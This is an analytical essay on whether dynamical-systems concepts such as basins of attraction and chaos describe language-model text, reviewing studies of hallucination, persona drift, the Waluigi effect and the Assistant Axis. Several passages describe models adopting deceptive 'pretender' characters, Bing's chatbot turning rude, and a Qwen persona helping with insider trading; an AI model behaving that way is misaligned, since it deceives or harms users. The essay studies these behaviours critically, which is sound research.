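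Linear, polynomial and spline maps of the current coordinate predicted new texts about equally well, so the data do not support the cubic term over a straight line. Adding the previous value, *x*_{*n*−1}, improved the predictions at every temperature, by 1.1 to 8.0 per cent. This is direct evidence that the coordinate alone is not a complete state.

Johnson and colleagues also pushed the hidden states in four other directions. The change in repetition correlated strongly with the later change in *x_n* (0.84) but only weakly with the immediate change (0.20). They conclude that this coordinate organises the system's development. However, the coordinate is designed to track repetition, so it should rise later whenever a push makes the text more repetitive, whatever the mechanism.

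Keeping more dimensions loses less information but may still lose some. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tracks hidden states from sentence to sentence along about 9,800 paths, but the 40 dimensions it keeps capture only about half the variance. The paper also filters out small moves to reduce jitter. This filter would remove a slow drift made of small steps, and the remaining large steps could look like jumps between separate regions.

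### Hallucination as a basin

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) argues that false answers have their own basin of attraction, which is easy to enter and hard to leave. Akarlar sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B at a temperature of 0.7. For 27 prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were false. For example, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" correctly 3 times, with Naypyidaw, and incorrectly 17 times, typically with Yangon.

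Correct and false runs start from the same prompt, so their next-token probabilities are identical before the first token is generated. After that token, the probabilities differed sharply for 23 of the 25 prompts analysed. Akarlar describes this as an immediate commitment. But for prompts like the one about Myanmar, the first token begins the answer, so the runs have to diverge there.

The main evidence comes from activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another. At the first generated token, Akarlar replaced the hidden state at one layer of a correct run with the state from a false run, or the reverse, then let the model continue. Akarlar ran 24 trials in each direction at each of the 28 layers. Patching corrupted up to 87.5 per cent of correct runs (at layer 20) but repaired at most 33.3 per cent of false ones (at layer 24).

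Unequal base rates could produce this asymmetry without any basin. When the model restarted on these prompts, it was correct only 10.4 per cent of the time. A patch that scrambled a run and made it restart would therefore corrupt many runs and repair few. The outcomes below are averages of Akarlar's published results over all 28 layers. The averages for the final outcomes are a new calculation.

| Run before the patch | Ended correct | Ended false | Neither |
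|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 15.5% | 68.0% | 16.5% |
| False | 15.9% | 67.3% | 16.8% |

The outcome was almost the same whether the run had started out correct or false. If false answers had a basin, runs that were already false should have ended false more often. The averages look more like what fresh samples from the prompt would give, with little influence from either the original run or the inserted state.

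Chance can also explain the results at the best layers. If the true rates were 68 per cent for corruption and 16 per cent for repair at every layer, and the trials were independent, the highest rate observed for each would have a slightly better than even chance of appearing in at least one of the 28 layers. Akarlar measured corruption at layer 20 again in another part of the study and got 58.3 per cent instead of 87.5. Akarlar calls the best-layer results exploratory.

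Patching four tokens in a row instead of one raised the number of repairs from 3 to 8 out of 24. Akarlar takes this as a sign of a deep basin that requires sustained intervention to leave. But corruptions also rose, from 14 to 18, so longer patches may simply have a larger effect in both directions.

Akarlar also found that the hidden state at the end of the prompt predicts how often the model will hallucinate, with a correlation of 0.78. But the correlation was not significant within any of the three kinds of prompt that Akarlar tested separately. It was −0.05 for prompts about invented things, −0.20 for prompts with a false premise and 0.45 for factual questions. The hidden state therefore seems mostly to reflect the kind of prompt, which is useful for detecting the risk of hallucination but is not evidence of a basin.

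The paper's controls test only repair. A control for corruption would insert the state from a second correct run of the same prompt. If that also made two-thirds of correct runs false, the insertion procedure would be causing the damage. A direct test for a basin would keep the first token fixed, push the hidden state by increasing amounts, and compare the results with untouched runs from the same token. In a basin, the effects of small pushes should fade, and the answer should survive until the push crosses a threshold. The scoring would also have to recognise when a model writes "Yangon" and then corrects itself.

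## Whether generated characters recover from disturbance

Suppose a model is writing the lines of a patient teacher, and someone inserts a line in which the teacher snaps at a pupil. The teacher's next lines may well be patient again. This might mean the character is an attractor, as semiotic physics suggests, but we would also expect it of any character who is patient most of the time.

### What counts as recovery

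A character has a basin of attraction if the text returns to that character without outside help after a disturbance below some size. The text can return only to an earlier pattern, such as a teacher being patient in nine replies out of ten, and not to an earlier state, because the context now contains the disturbance. An experimenter therefore has to compare disturbed runs with undisturbed runs from the same starting point.

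Outside help includes a pupil who asks the teacher to calm down, and software that repeats the description of the teacher after the lapse. If the text becomes patient again after either one, the experiment has shown only that some input can bring the patient character back. A description that stays in the prompt throughout is not outside help, because it is a fixed condition, like the prompt in Jones's soft-token loop.

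A persistent character lasts a long time if left alone but, like a long run in the two-token chain, may not survive a disturbance. If the character's patience fades even in undisturbed texts, the character is drifting, and a disturbed text could come to resemble the undisturbed ones again after both have lost the character. The disturbance might also switch the text to another character, such as a strict teacher, who then persists.

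### The Waluigi argument

In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Cleo Nardo (2023) called a well-behaved character Luigi and its opposite Waluigi, after the Nintendo characters. The Waluigi effect is the claim that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to elicit the opposite property. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* (2023) separates this from a stronger claim, the "Waluigi Collapse Conjecture", that the opposite character is an attractor.

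Nardo gives three reasons for the effect. Rules tend to appear in texts where somebody breaks them, so a forum that bans talk of pink elephants has probably had people talking about them. A description of a character mostly specifies which traits matter, and reversing those traits takes little extra information. Stories also tend to pair a hero with a villain who has the opposite traits.

The argument for collapse also relies on an asymmetry between sincere and pretending characters. In Nardo's example, the prompt shows a character called Bob agreeing that croissants are terrible. Bob might hate croissants, or he might love them and be hiding it from an anti-croissant tyranny. The model's predictions mix the two possibilities. If Bob ever declares his love of croissants, that line rules out the sincere Bob. No line could rule out the pretender, because a pretender says whatever the sincere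 character would say. Nardo concludes that in a long enough conversation, the model always ends up portraying the pretender and never switches back.

As evidence, Nardo cites conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned rude and did not become polite again. But these are a biased sample, taken from a list of the chatbot's bad behaviour, and Nardo does not count how many conversations went each way. One commenter had never seen a collapse and suspected that the short examples were cherry-picked. Others pointed out that villains in fiction sometimes reform, or turn out to have been acting under orders. Such plots are probably less common than a hero's betrayal, which would make a return to politeness less likely but not impossible.

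### The reply from probability

Nardo's argument leaves out the evidence that accumulates while nothing happens. A commenter imagined a sincere character who always writes "A" and a pretender who writes "A" or "B" with equal probability. The model starts with a weight of one half on each. Every "A" halves the odds that the character is the pretender, so the chance of a "B" keeps falling. The probability of *n* A's in a row is

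½ + ½ × (½)^*n*

which approaches one half as *n* grows. Half of all texts therefore never contain a "B", however long they get. Another commenter, on the Alignment Forum copy of the post, explained why. Sampling one symbol at a time from an exact Bayesian mixture gives the same texts, with the same probabilities, as choosing one character at the start and keeping to it.

A finite context window weakens this reply. If the model can read only the last ten symbols, the weight on the pretender never falls below 1/1,025. Suppose also that a pretender writes only B's after its first "B". The text then switches to B's after about 2,050 symbols on average and never switches back.

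How much the window matters depends on how often the pretender slips. With a window of 1,000 symbols, the average wait in this example is about 10^301 symbols, so the collapse would never happen in practice. But if the pretender slips only once in 1,000 symbols, a whole window of A's is weak evidence of sincerity. The pretender keeps a weight of 0.27, and the average wait is only about 3,700 symbols. (The waiting times are new calculations.)

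Nardo softened the claim in the comments, saying that the collapsed characters are only approximately absorbing and that the text can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word. Nardo also doubted that "attractor" was the right word for a state that the text can enter in a single token but hardly ever leaves.

A second example has two characters who both sometimes give unkind replies, so no single reply can eliminate either. The first gives a kind reply with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.6, and the model puts a weight of 0.1 on the second. The next reply is then kind with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.87. Bayes' rule gives the new weight on the second character:

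- after a kind reply, 0.06/0.87 = 0.069
- after an unkind reply, 0.04/0.13 = 0.308

The average of the two, weighted by how often each reply occurs, is 0.87 × 0.069 + 0.13 × 0.308 = 0.1, the same as before. This holds for any two characters. If *w* is the weight on the second, *P*₂(*x*) is the probability that the second gives reply *x*, and *P*(*x*) is the probability under the mixture, the expected new weight is

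Σ_x *P*(*x*) × *w P*₂(*x*)/*P*(*x*) = *w* Σ_x *P*₂(*x*) = *w*

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

Each run still converges on one character. Each kind reply multiplies the odds of the second character by 2/3, and each unkind reply multiplies them by 4. The second character's weight eventually approaches 0 in 90 per cent of runs and 1 in the other 10 per cent. The weight typically falls below 0.01 after about 11 replies or rises above 0.99 after about 22. After that, the text looks as if it has settled into a basin.

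To see that it hasn't, suppose the weight on the second character has fallen to 0.001, and an experimenter inserts several unkind replies.

| Unkind replies inserted | New weight on the second character | Average share of kind replies from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 90.0% |
| 3 | 0.060 | 88.2% |
| 5 | 0.506 | 74.8% |
| 8 | 0.985 | 60.5% |

After three insertions, 94 per cent of runs return to the first character and the other 6 per cent lock into the second. The average share of kind replies stays at 88.2 per cent however long the runs continue, whereas a restoring force would move it back towards the average of the undisturbed runs. The high rate of return therefore does not show that the character recovers. A threshold is not evidence of a basin either, because the outcome changes sharply between three and eight insertions even without a restoring force.

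### What would create a restoring force

The calculation assumes unlimited context, plain sampling at temperature 1 and perfect Bayesian updating. Real generation departs from all three.

Forgetting can create a restoring force if the prompt still describes the original character. Suppose each new reply reduced the influence of earlier evidence by 10 per cent, but the description kept its full influence. The effect of an insertion on the log odds would then halve about every seven replies, while the description would keep favouring the original character. Without such a description, forgetting would also erode the evidence for the original character.

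A low temperature can have a similar effect. If each reply in the example were a single token, a temperature of 0.25 would raise the second character's share of kind replies from 60 to 84 per cent, making its text more like the first character's. Below a temperature of about 0.33, the odds of the second character tend to fall from any starting weight below 1, so the text returns to the first character. A low temperature favours kind replies here only because both characters are usually kind. If the second were usually unkind, a low temperature would make it more likely to persist.

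A mixture can also contain characters who recover on their own. People in real text lose their temper and then apologise, and a model that had learned this pattern could return to kind behaviour without changing the weight on any character. One commenter on the Alignment Forum copy predicted that training on conversations in which an assistant corrects its small lapses would create a deep basin.

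Nardo was more pessimistic about training on human ratings, because a pretender would also give the answers that raters like. A critic replied that training can strengthen a pretender relative to a sincere character only if the two behave differently during training. The critic is right, but this gives no reason to expect training to remove the pretender either. Neither side had measured whether such training makes a character recover.

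Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property on three synthetic tasks in which the order of the data does not matter. The property requires a model's prediction for the next item to equal its prediction for any later item, averaged over everything it might generate in between. In the example with kind replies, the model should expect 87 per cent of replies to be kind at every future position. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated the property in some settings. It held over short generated sequences, but predictions drifted over longer ones. Describing a model as an exact mixture is therefore only an approximation, even on simple data. The violations do not establish a restoring force, because predictions can drift away from a character as well as back toward it.

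### Drift in long conversations

Early chat models often failed to stay in character even when nothing deliberately disturbed them. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, a set of standing instructions at the start of the context. One prompt told the model always to reply in French. To score a round, the researchers replaced the partner's message with a test question and had a program check whether the answer followed the prompt. The test question did not stay in the conversation, so it could not affect later rounds.

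Across 200 conversations, the models followed their own instructions less and less as the dialogue went on and began to follow their partner's. Li and colleagues also ran conversations in which the partner had no system prompt, and they conclude from these that the partner's instructions did not cause the drift. They suspect the drift occurs because attention to the system prompt fades. In one attention head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the prompt's share of attention stayed almost constant within a reply but dropped from one reply to the next. They acknowledge that this drop accompanies the drift but may not cause it.

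Repeating the persona slows drift but does not stop it. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), software repeated the full persona three times during each of 200 simulated conversations, and the average persona score still fell from 26.3 to 13.2. Repeating the persona or reminding the model to reflect on it reduced the later rate of decline by 22 to 38 per cent, compared with conversations that had no reminders. Instructions about specific behaviours, given whenever the score had dropped too far, reduced that rate by 87 per cent. These interventions were all external, so even a complete reversal would not have counted as recovery.

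Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift levels off because restoring forces balance it. They compared Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2 models with GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for behaviour that follows the user's goal. At each turn, they calculated *D*, a measure of how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ. They then fitted

*D*(next) − *D* = *a* + *b D* + noise

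and interpreted a negative *b* as a restoring force towards the level −*a*/*b*.

But *b* would be negative even if no turn had any effect on the next. Suppose *D* varies at random around 17. After a turn at 20, the next turn would average 17, a change of −3, and after a turn at 14, the average change would be +3. The regression would then give *b* = −1 and a correlation of about −0.7. The data are still evidence that *D* did not keep growing over these short conversations.

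The paper's theoretical bound on the distance from equilibrium assumes that the distance shrinks by a constant factor each turn, so it does not establish a restoring force either. For strong reminders, the bound eventually becomes negative, which is impossible for a distance.

When the program restated the user's goal at turns 4 and 7, *D* dropped at once in most models, and in some cases it later rose again. If the reminder is treated as the disturbance, the later rise looks like a return to the drifted state, away from the behaviour the user wanted.

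### The default persona and the Assistant Axis

Chat models also have a default character, the helpful assistant that developers train them to play. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tracked this character inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. It built on *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), which found directions in the hidden states that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. A researcher can monitor a trait by measuring how far the hidden states lie along its direction, or change the trait by pushing them along it. According to Lu and colleagues, these directions can also reveal changes in character caused by further training.

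Lu and colleagues had each model play 275 roles, such as a jester or a ghost, and averaged the hidden states for each role. The Assistant Axis runs from the average of the roles to the average for the model answering as itself. For each of four kinds of topic, the researchers then had other models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in conversations about the nature of AI.

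The content of the latest user message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variance in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. If so, the default persona would come back as soon as the user changed the subject, and the new message would explain its return without a basin. But the two figures do not show that the previous position matters little. Consecutive messages are usually similar, so the latest message would predict little of the change whether or not the previous position mattered. Predicting each position from both the latest message and the previous position would separate the two effects.

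One case study by Lu and colleagues comes closer to testing recovery. In the first message, the user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and the model's position moved far from the assistant end. The user later asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the position gradually returned to the assistant range. The model then refused to help with a fake passport in half of its sampled replies, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical questions. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence of an "Assistant attractor".

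The return is notable because the original instruction was still in the context. But the ordinary questions helped the persona return, and the position moved away again when the user asked about the broker's background. This is also only one conversation. A return while the user sent messages that favoured neither character would be better evidence of recovery.

The researchers also built an artificial restoring force. Whenever a hidden state fell below a chosen position on the axis, their program moved it back up to that position. This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on requests that assigned the model a harmful persona, without reducing average performance on four tests of ability. The correction should have made less difference if the models already had a strong restoring force.

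But a single axis can't identify a character. An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the assistant, so a character could return to its earlier position on the axis even though its other traits had changed. Lu and colleagues also note that their users were simulated, that none of the three models was a frontier model, and that a persona may not correspond to a straight line in the hidden states.

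### An agent that stopped being Paul

The closest test of recovery came from a software fault. "Paul" was a personal assistant based on Claude Opus 4.5, with a persona in its system prompt. Software regularly sent it "heartbeat" messages to make it check for tasks. In February 2026, it answered its user's greeting as if Paul were somebody else. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) found that the software had sent the persona only on the first turn, while later turns included the conversation but not the description of Paul.

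In the main experiment, each session received 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats and then a message from the user. The agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions without the persona prompt, for example by calling Paul someone else, and in none of the 20 sessions with it. Without the prompt, all ten sessions with a single heartbeat failed, and more heartbeats did not make failure more likely, so the change seems to be abrupt rather than gradual.

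The conversation could sometimes sustain the character Paul without the prompt. In 20 sessions where a conversation with a person, full of references to Paul, replaced the heartbeat, the agent never treated Paul as someone else. The character persisted in these sessions, but a short automated exchange could end that persistence.

After the user pointed out that they were already talking, only 13 of the 37 affected agents behaved normally again. Fraile Navarro then repeated the experiment and asked agents whose ordinary behaviour seemed to have recovered with outside help, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the persona prompt. These counts use a coding scheme that he developed after seeing the replies. Under the scheme fixed in advance, the counts were 0 of 18 and 15 of 17.

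In another five sessions, the prompt was removed for one turn and then restored. Each time, the agent treated Paul as someone else while the prompt was absent and spoke as Paul once it was restored, even though the reply it had given without the prompt was still in the conversation. If the prompt counts as a fixed condition, its brief absence is the disturbance, and these five sessions are examples of recovery. But because the prompt is a direct instruction to be Paul, they provide little evidence about whether a character can recover when only the generated text sustains it.

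The agents without the prompt usually identified as Claude, the default assistant. Training may have made that default more stable than an assigned persona, and the surrounding software's system prompt may also have favoured it. Fraile Navarro tested only one persona on one model, so the result may not generalise.

### An experiment that would test recovery

A limited search found no study that meets the full definition, and no attempt to disturb a character in a base model and measure its recovery. Base models matter because the theory in *Simulators* is about them and because they have no trained default character to return to.

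| Study | Model | Did the disturbance stay in the context? | Undisturbed control runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Chat | Yes, the partner's replies stayed | No, only runs in which the partner had no instructions |
| Dongre and colleagues | Chat | Yes, the reminders stayed | Yes |
| Lu and colleagues, broker conversation | Chat | Yes, the instruction stayed | No |
| Fraile Navarro | Chat | The earlier replies stayed, and some runs restored the missing prompt | Yes |

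A better experiment could use the patient teacher. A short opening would introduce the teacher, and the pupils' lines would come from a fixed script so that no pupil could react to a lapse. After 20 replies, the program would make three copies of the conversation. In the first, it would replace the teacher's last one, two, four or eight replies with impatient ones. In the second, it would replace the same replies with patient ones of the same length from another run, to measure the effect of the replacement itself. It would leave the third unchanged.

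The program would then generate another 100 replies from each copy, at temperature 1 and without truncation, and repeat this 200 times for each condition. Raters who did not know the condition would judge each reply. If 90 per cent of replies were patient in one condition and 75 per cent in another, the standard error of the difference at any position would be about 4 points, so the experiment could detect this 15-point gap. The main result would be how the gap between disturbed and undisturbed runs changed over the 100 replies.

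| Explanation | Undisturbed runs | Disturbed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Basin of attraction | Stay patient | The average returns to the undisturbed level after small disturbances but not after large ones |
| Exact mixture | Stay patient on average | The average stays where the disturbance put it |
| Drift | Become less patient | The gap may close because both groups have lost the character |
| Switch to another character | Stay patient | Many runs settle into a different, consistent style |

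The raters should judge only replies the model wrote after the disturbance. In Kaplanski's loops, the inserted text dominated the first measurement, so some runs appeared to leave a cluster that the model's own text had never entered. The inserted text should also vary, because his loops left their original cluster less often after repeated copies of one passage (54 to 58 per cent) than after a mixture of passages (74 to 79 per cent).

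The test should also measure more than patience, because the teacher could become patient again without still being Paul. The program could ask the teacher for a name, a history and an opinion of the pupils in a separate copy of the conversation, then discard the answers so that they did not influence the main run.

Finally, the experimenter should vary how long the impatient replies stay in the context. In one version they would stay throughout, and in another the program would delete them after ten replies but keep everything written since. If the teacher recovered only after the deletion, the recovery would depend on the program's memory rule, as it partly did in Kaplanski's loops. If the teacher recovered while the impatient replies were still there, in both a base model and a chat model, that would be good evidence that the character has its own basin.

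## Which theorems of dynamics apply to generated text

Saying that a character has a basin of attraction, or that a story is chaotic, claims more than a reader can see in the text. A sceptic can object that most people who use these words never check the extra claim. The words are useful in mathematics because "attractor" also covers nearby states that nobody has tried, and "chaos" implies a limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast. If nobody checks the conditions, "the model fell into an attractor" means no more than "the model kept repeating itself", and the second wording is safer because it doesn't imply that the repetition would survive a disturbance.

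A sceptic can raise a stronger objection, that a model's next-token probabilities and the sampling rule already fix the probability of every continuation, so describing sampled text in the terms of dynamics cannot add facts about it. At best, these terms make it easier to find regularities that would otherwise be hard to find, and they do this reliably only where a theorem applies.

Whether it applies depends mostly on the state. The table compares plain softmax sampling with a full window of fixed length, the same sampling with an unlimited context, and the soft-token loop that Jones studied. (Where no source is named below, the arguments and examples are new calculations.)

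| Result | Fixed window | Growing context | Soft-token loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence to one stationary distribution | Holds | Fails | Holds above a very high temperature |
| Poincaré recurrence and Kac's lemma | Hold | Fail | Hold on an attractor, but not on the way to it |
| Large deviations | Hold | Can fail | Not proved |
| Oseledets' theorem | Has no derivative to work with | Has no derivative to work with | Holds for dense models |
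| Brouwer's fixed-point theorem | Holds for distributions, not for texts | Fails | Holds |
| Noise-driven escape | Holds | Holds at each step, but the barrier may keep rising | Needs added noise |
| KAM theorem | No counterpart | No counterpart | No counterpart |

### Long-run averages and recurrence

Zekri and colleagues showed that the distribution over full context windows converges to a single stationary distribution. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* rules out cycles of fixed length to derive long-run frequencies, but that condition isn't needed for frequencies alone. For example, a chain that strictly alternates between A and B spends half its time on each.

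With a growing context, there is no stationary distribution. Every text gets one token longer at each step, so a stationary distribution would have to give texts of 101 tokens the same total probability as texts of 100 tokens, and likewise for every other length, which is impossible because infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to one.

The frequencies of recent tokens may not converge to the same values in every run either. Suppose a model writes only A's and B's, and gives A the probability (*a* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *a* is the number of A's among the *n* symbols so far. This is how an ideal learner would estimate the bias of an unknown coin. The share of A's converges in every run, but its limit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The first few symbols therefore influence the text forever. If the model counted only the last hundred symbols, the share of A's would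 approach one half in every run.

Poincaré's recurrence theorem applies to a rule that preserves a finite measure, such as a volume or a probability distribution. Almost every state in a region of positive measure then returns to that region infinitely often. If the system also cannot be split into separate parts, the average return time is one divided by the region's share of the measure, by Kac's lemma.

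If GPT-3's long-run text averaged 3 bits of surprisal per token, a typical full window of 2,048 tokens would have a stationary probability of about 2^−6144, or 10^−1850, and would recur after about 10^1850 tokens on average. A computer that had written a billion tokens a second since the Big Bang would have produced about 4 × 10^26 tokens.

Shorter patterns recur sooner. If one window in 10,000 ends in a certain phrase, that phrase recurs every 10,000 tokens on average. This is correct and easy to check, but dividing the length of the text by the number of occurrences gives the same answer.

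In the soft-token loop, the attractor "The existence" has three states, each with probability one third and a return time of three steps. A trajectory that starts elsewhere approaches these states and never returns to its starting point. This doesn't contradict Poincaré's theorem, because the starting point has probability zero under the distribution that the loop preserves.

### How fast unusual texts become rare

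Large deviation theory applies to a finite Markov chain, such as the one whose states are full context windows. The probability of an unusual long-run average falls roughly as exp(−*N I*), where *N* is the length of the text and the rate *I* includes the entropy term that Proposition 2 of semiotic physics left out.

In the two-token chain at temperature 1, the rate for the event that at least 60 per cent of tokens are A is about 0.00037, compared with 0.020 for a fair coin. At 1,000 tokens, the exponential factor is about 0.69 for the chain and 2 × 10^−9 for the coin. The chain produces long runs of the same token, which make uneven texts common. The theorem holds for both, but for the chain it is of little use below several thousand tokens.

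For the model that estimates a coin's bias from an unlimited context, the same event has a probability of about 0.4 at any length, so the probability does not decay exponentially. Large deviation theorems also exist for some deterministic chaotic maps, but they require strict conditions. Nobody has shown that the soft-token loop meets these conditions, and even the evidence that it is chaotic is only numerical.

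### Exponents and fixed points

Oseledets' theorem guarantees that Lyapunov exponents exist for a differentiable map that preserves a probability distribution, provided there is a limit on how strongly the map stretches small differences on average. Jones shows that his loop meets these conditions for dense models. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its weights, the map can jump when the choice of weights changes, so his argument does not apply.

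The theorem does not imply that an exponent is positive, or that every start gives the same one. At a steering strength of 0.0652 and a temperature of about 0.7, Jones measured an exponent of +0.095 from one start and −1.29 from another. Speaking of "the" Lyapunov exponent of a model is therefore misleading, even with all its settings fixed. The theorem's conditions cannot be stated for text made of tokens, since a token cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount.

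Brouwer's theorem has a similar limit, because it needs a continuous region and tokens are discrete. For example, a greedy rule that writes A after B and B after A has no fixed point. But the probability distributions over a finite set of windows do form a suitable region, and each step of generation moves them continuously. So at least one stationary distribution exists, even with truncated sampling, though it may not be unique. The argument fails when the context grows, because the probability keeps moving to longer texts.

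Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the soft-token loop has a fixed point, but that point need not attract any other starting point. Jones needs Banach's theorem and a very high temperature to get a fixed point that attracts every starting point.

### Escape and the KAM theorem

The theory of noise-driven escape fits sampled text best, because the softmax gives the exponential law for leaving a repetition loop. Farid also tried a comparison that follows less directly from the softmax. In theory, any system with wells should leave its periodic motion once the barrier falls to a few times the noise, and the exact ratio of barrier to noise should depend on the observation time. For a two-well oscillator observed for about 98 periods, the expected ratio is 4.9.

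He measured determinism, the share of near-returns to earlier states that belong to longer repeated stretches. The oscillator's determinism rose most steeply between ratios of 3.1 and 5.6. GPT-2's median determinism rose from 0.37 to 0.82 between ratios of about 5.6 and 12. The two ranges are close enough to suggest a common pattern, but the GPT-2 results come from five prompts that differed widely.

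The Kolmogorov–Arnold–Moser (KAM) theorem has no counterpart in text generation, although the seminar group behind semiotic physics hoped to use it. The classic example is a planetary system, whose planets would follow regular orbits forever if they did not pull on one another. The theorem shows that most such regular motions survive a sufficiently weak disturbance. It requires a Hamiltonian system, in which positions are paired with momenta and the motion preserves volume. The system must also be nearly integrable, meaning close to one whose motion is entirely regular.

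A sliding window violates these conditions because it drops its oldest token at each step. Two windows that differ only in that token become identical once the model adds the same token to both, whereas Hamiltonian motion never merges two states. A growing context keeps every token, but it has no momenta and no regular orbits to disturb. The soft-token system has attracting loops that shrink differences between states, so it doesn't preserve volume either. The softmax assigns each candidate token an "energy", but this only sets the odds of the next draw and isn't conserved.

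### Strict chaos and finite-time chaos

A deterministic system with a finite number *N* of states must visit some state twice in its first *N* + 1 steps, and everything that followed the first visit then follows the second. Greedy decoding with a full context window is such a system, so it always ends in a loop and cannot be chaotic in the strict sense.

The Lyapunov exponent leads to the same conclusion. Distances between different states can take only finitely many values, so they cannot grow or shrink exponentially forever. The long-run growth rate is zero, or minus infinity if the two runs merge.

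A text that never repeats is not necessarily chaotic. A model with an unlimited context could count 1, 2, 3 and so on without ever repeating a state or magnifying a small difference. Sampled text can also avoid repetition because the draws are random, like a series of coin tosses.

The soft-token map can be chaotic in the strict sense because its states are real numbers. But the computer that simulates it has finitely many states, so the simulation must eventually repeat. At one chaotic setting, Jones estimates that the attractor has a dimension of 1.26. With 16-digit arithmetic, it would contain roughly 10^(16 × 1.26), or 10^20, distinguishable states. If rounding moved the system among them roughly at random, the first repeat would come after about the square root of that number, or 10^10 steps. By this rough estimate, his runs of 100,000 steps are far too short for forced repetition to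 matter.

Researchers therefore measure growth over a finite time. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent over *K* steps is

Λ_*K* = (1/*K*) ln(greatest factor by which *K* steps stretch a tiny difference)

While it stays positive, it can predict when two runs will separate, even if both would eventually repeat. It did so in Jones's batch test.

In a finite run, a slow approach to a loop can still look like chaos. Jones took 96 settings labelled chaotic from each of two scans and ran them for longer. In one scan 86 remained chaotic, and in the other 92 did. Of 235 such settings near the end of a series of period doublings, only 135 remained chaotic. In his longest runs, the trajectories that settled took between 600 and 97,500 steps to do so.

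Rounding can also produce a false positive exponent. Jones resets the gap between two runs to a chosen size. If that size is smaller than the rounding error, the gap jumps back to the size of the error at every step, which looks like growth. In his simple model of this effect, making the chosen size ten times smaller raises a false exponent by about 2.3 but doesn't change a real one.

### Which correspondences have evidence

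Farid treats a language model as three dynamical systems, which he calls clocks: the passage of vectors through the layers, the training of the weights, and the generation of text. A table in his November 2026 preprint matches fifteen concepts from dynamics to behaviour on each clock. He marks a match as proved if someone has proved it for a model of the system, as measured if someone has observed it in trained networks, and otherwise as conjecture. These are his entries for generation.

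| Concept | Behaviour in generation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | One token repeated | Measured |
| Linear stability | Factors in the derivative of the soft-token loop | Measured |
| Finite-time Lyapunov exponent | Separation of nearby runs | Measured |
| Criticality | Power laws near a critical temperature | Measured |
| Periodic orbit | Repetition loops and alternating paraphrases | Measured |
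| Period doubling | Feigenbaum's ratios in the soft-token loop | Measured |
| Phase transition | Repetitive text at low temperature, incoherent text at high | Measured |
| Noise-driven escape | Leaving a repetition loop | Proved and measured |
| Synchronisation | Collective behaviour of interacting models | Proved |
| Basin of attraction | Prompts that do or do not lead to loops | Conjecture |
| Metastability | Long coherent stretches before the text drifts | Conjecture |
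| Fractal boundaries; saddles and ghosts; Koopman methods; conservation laws | None | No study found |

Basins and long coherent stretches matter most for the claim that stories and characters are stable, but both are conjectures. Farid proposes testing the conjecture about coherent stretches by measuring how long texts stay coherent at different temperatures. If these stretches are metastable, their average length should depend exponentially on some barrier.

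Several entries are less reliable than they appear. The evidence for linear stability and period doubling comes entirely from the soft-token loop, so it isn't evidence about ordinary sampled text. Farid marks the Lyapunov exponent as measured but writes elsewhere in the paper that nobody has measured it for text generation. He also lists no study of ghosts, the slow regions that remain after a fixed point or loop disappears, although Jones timed trajectories through several of them. The label "measured" understates the evidence for periodic orbits, since Jones proved that some exist in his loop.

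Farid gives a reason for caution in each of three cases: layers, training and generation. A pass through the layers takes only about 6 to 100 steps, so ideas about long-run behavior need finite-time versions. The data and learning rate change during training, so the update rule is not fixed. During generation, the context keeps growing and never repeats, so loops and attractors can exist only in the recent tokens.

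He is the preprint's only author and takes responsibility for the result. An AI assistant, Claude, helped him search and check the literature, draft the text, and write and run the code. The table is a useful guide to the field, but its labels are one researcher's judgement.

### Predictions fixed before the data

Defenders of the approach can reply that a description is justified if it predicts something that would be hard to predict without it. A forecast is most convincing when the researcher records it before collecting the data. Jones did this for several forecasts and fixed the design of other tests in advance.

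| What he fixed in advance | Result |
|---|---|
| Times to pass slowly through four new folds | 41 of 48 designated forecasts were within one trip, but neither round met its own criterion |
| Positions of the edges of longer loops near a fold | All were within 3 per cent of the measured distance from the fold |
| Growth of small differences added on purpose | Typical times were 0.87 to 1.18 times those predicted, but too many periodic runs also separated |
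| Comparison of Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters | The larger model was chaotic at more temperatures on all eight prompts |
| Effect of chaos on the accuracy of ordinary sampled answers | None found |

The forecast of the loops' positions concerns a family of texts that contain more and more copies of "is it". Each extra copy lengthens the loop by two steps and moves it closer to the fold. If *M* is the number of word pairs of this kind in the loop, the distance from the fold is approximately

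0.0266/(*M* + 0.15)²

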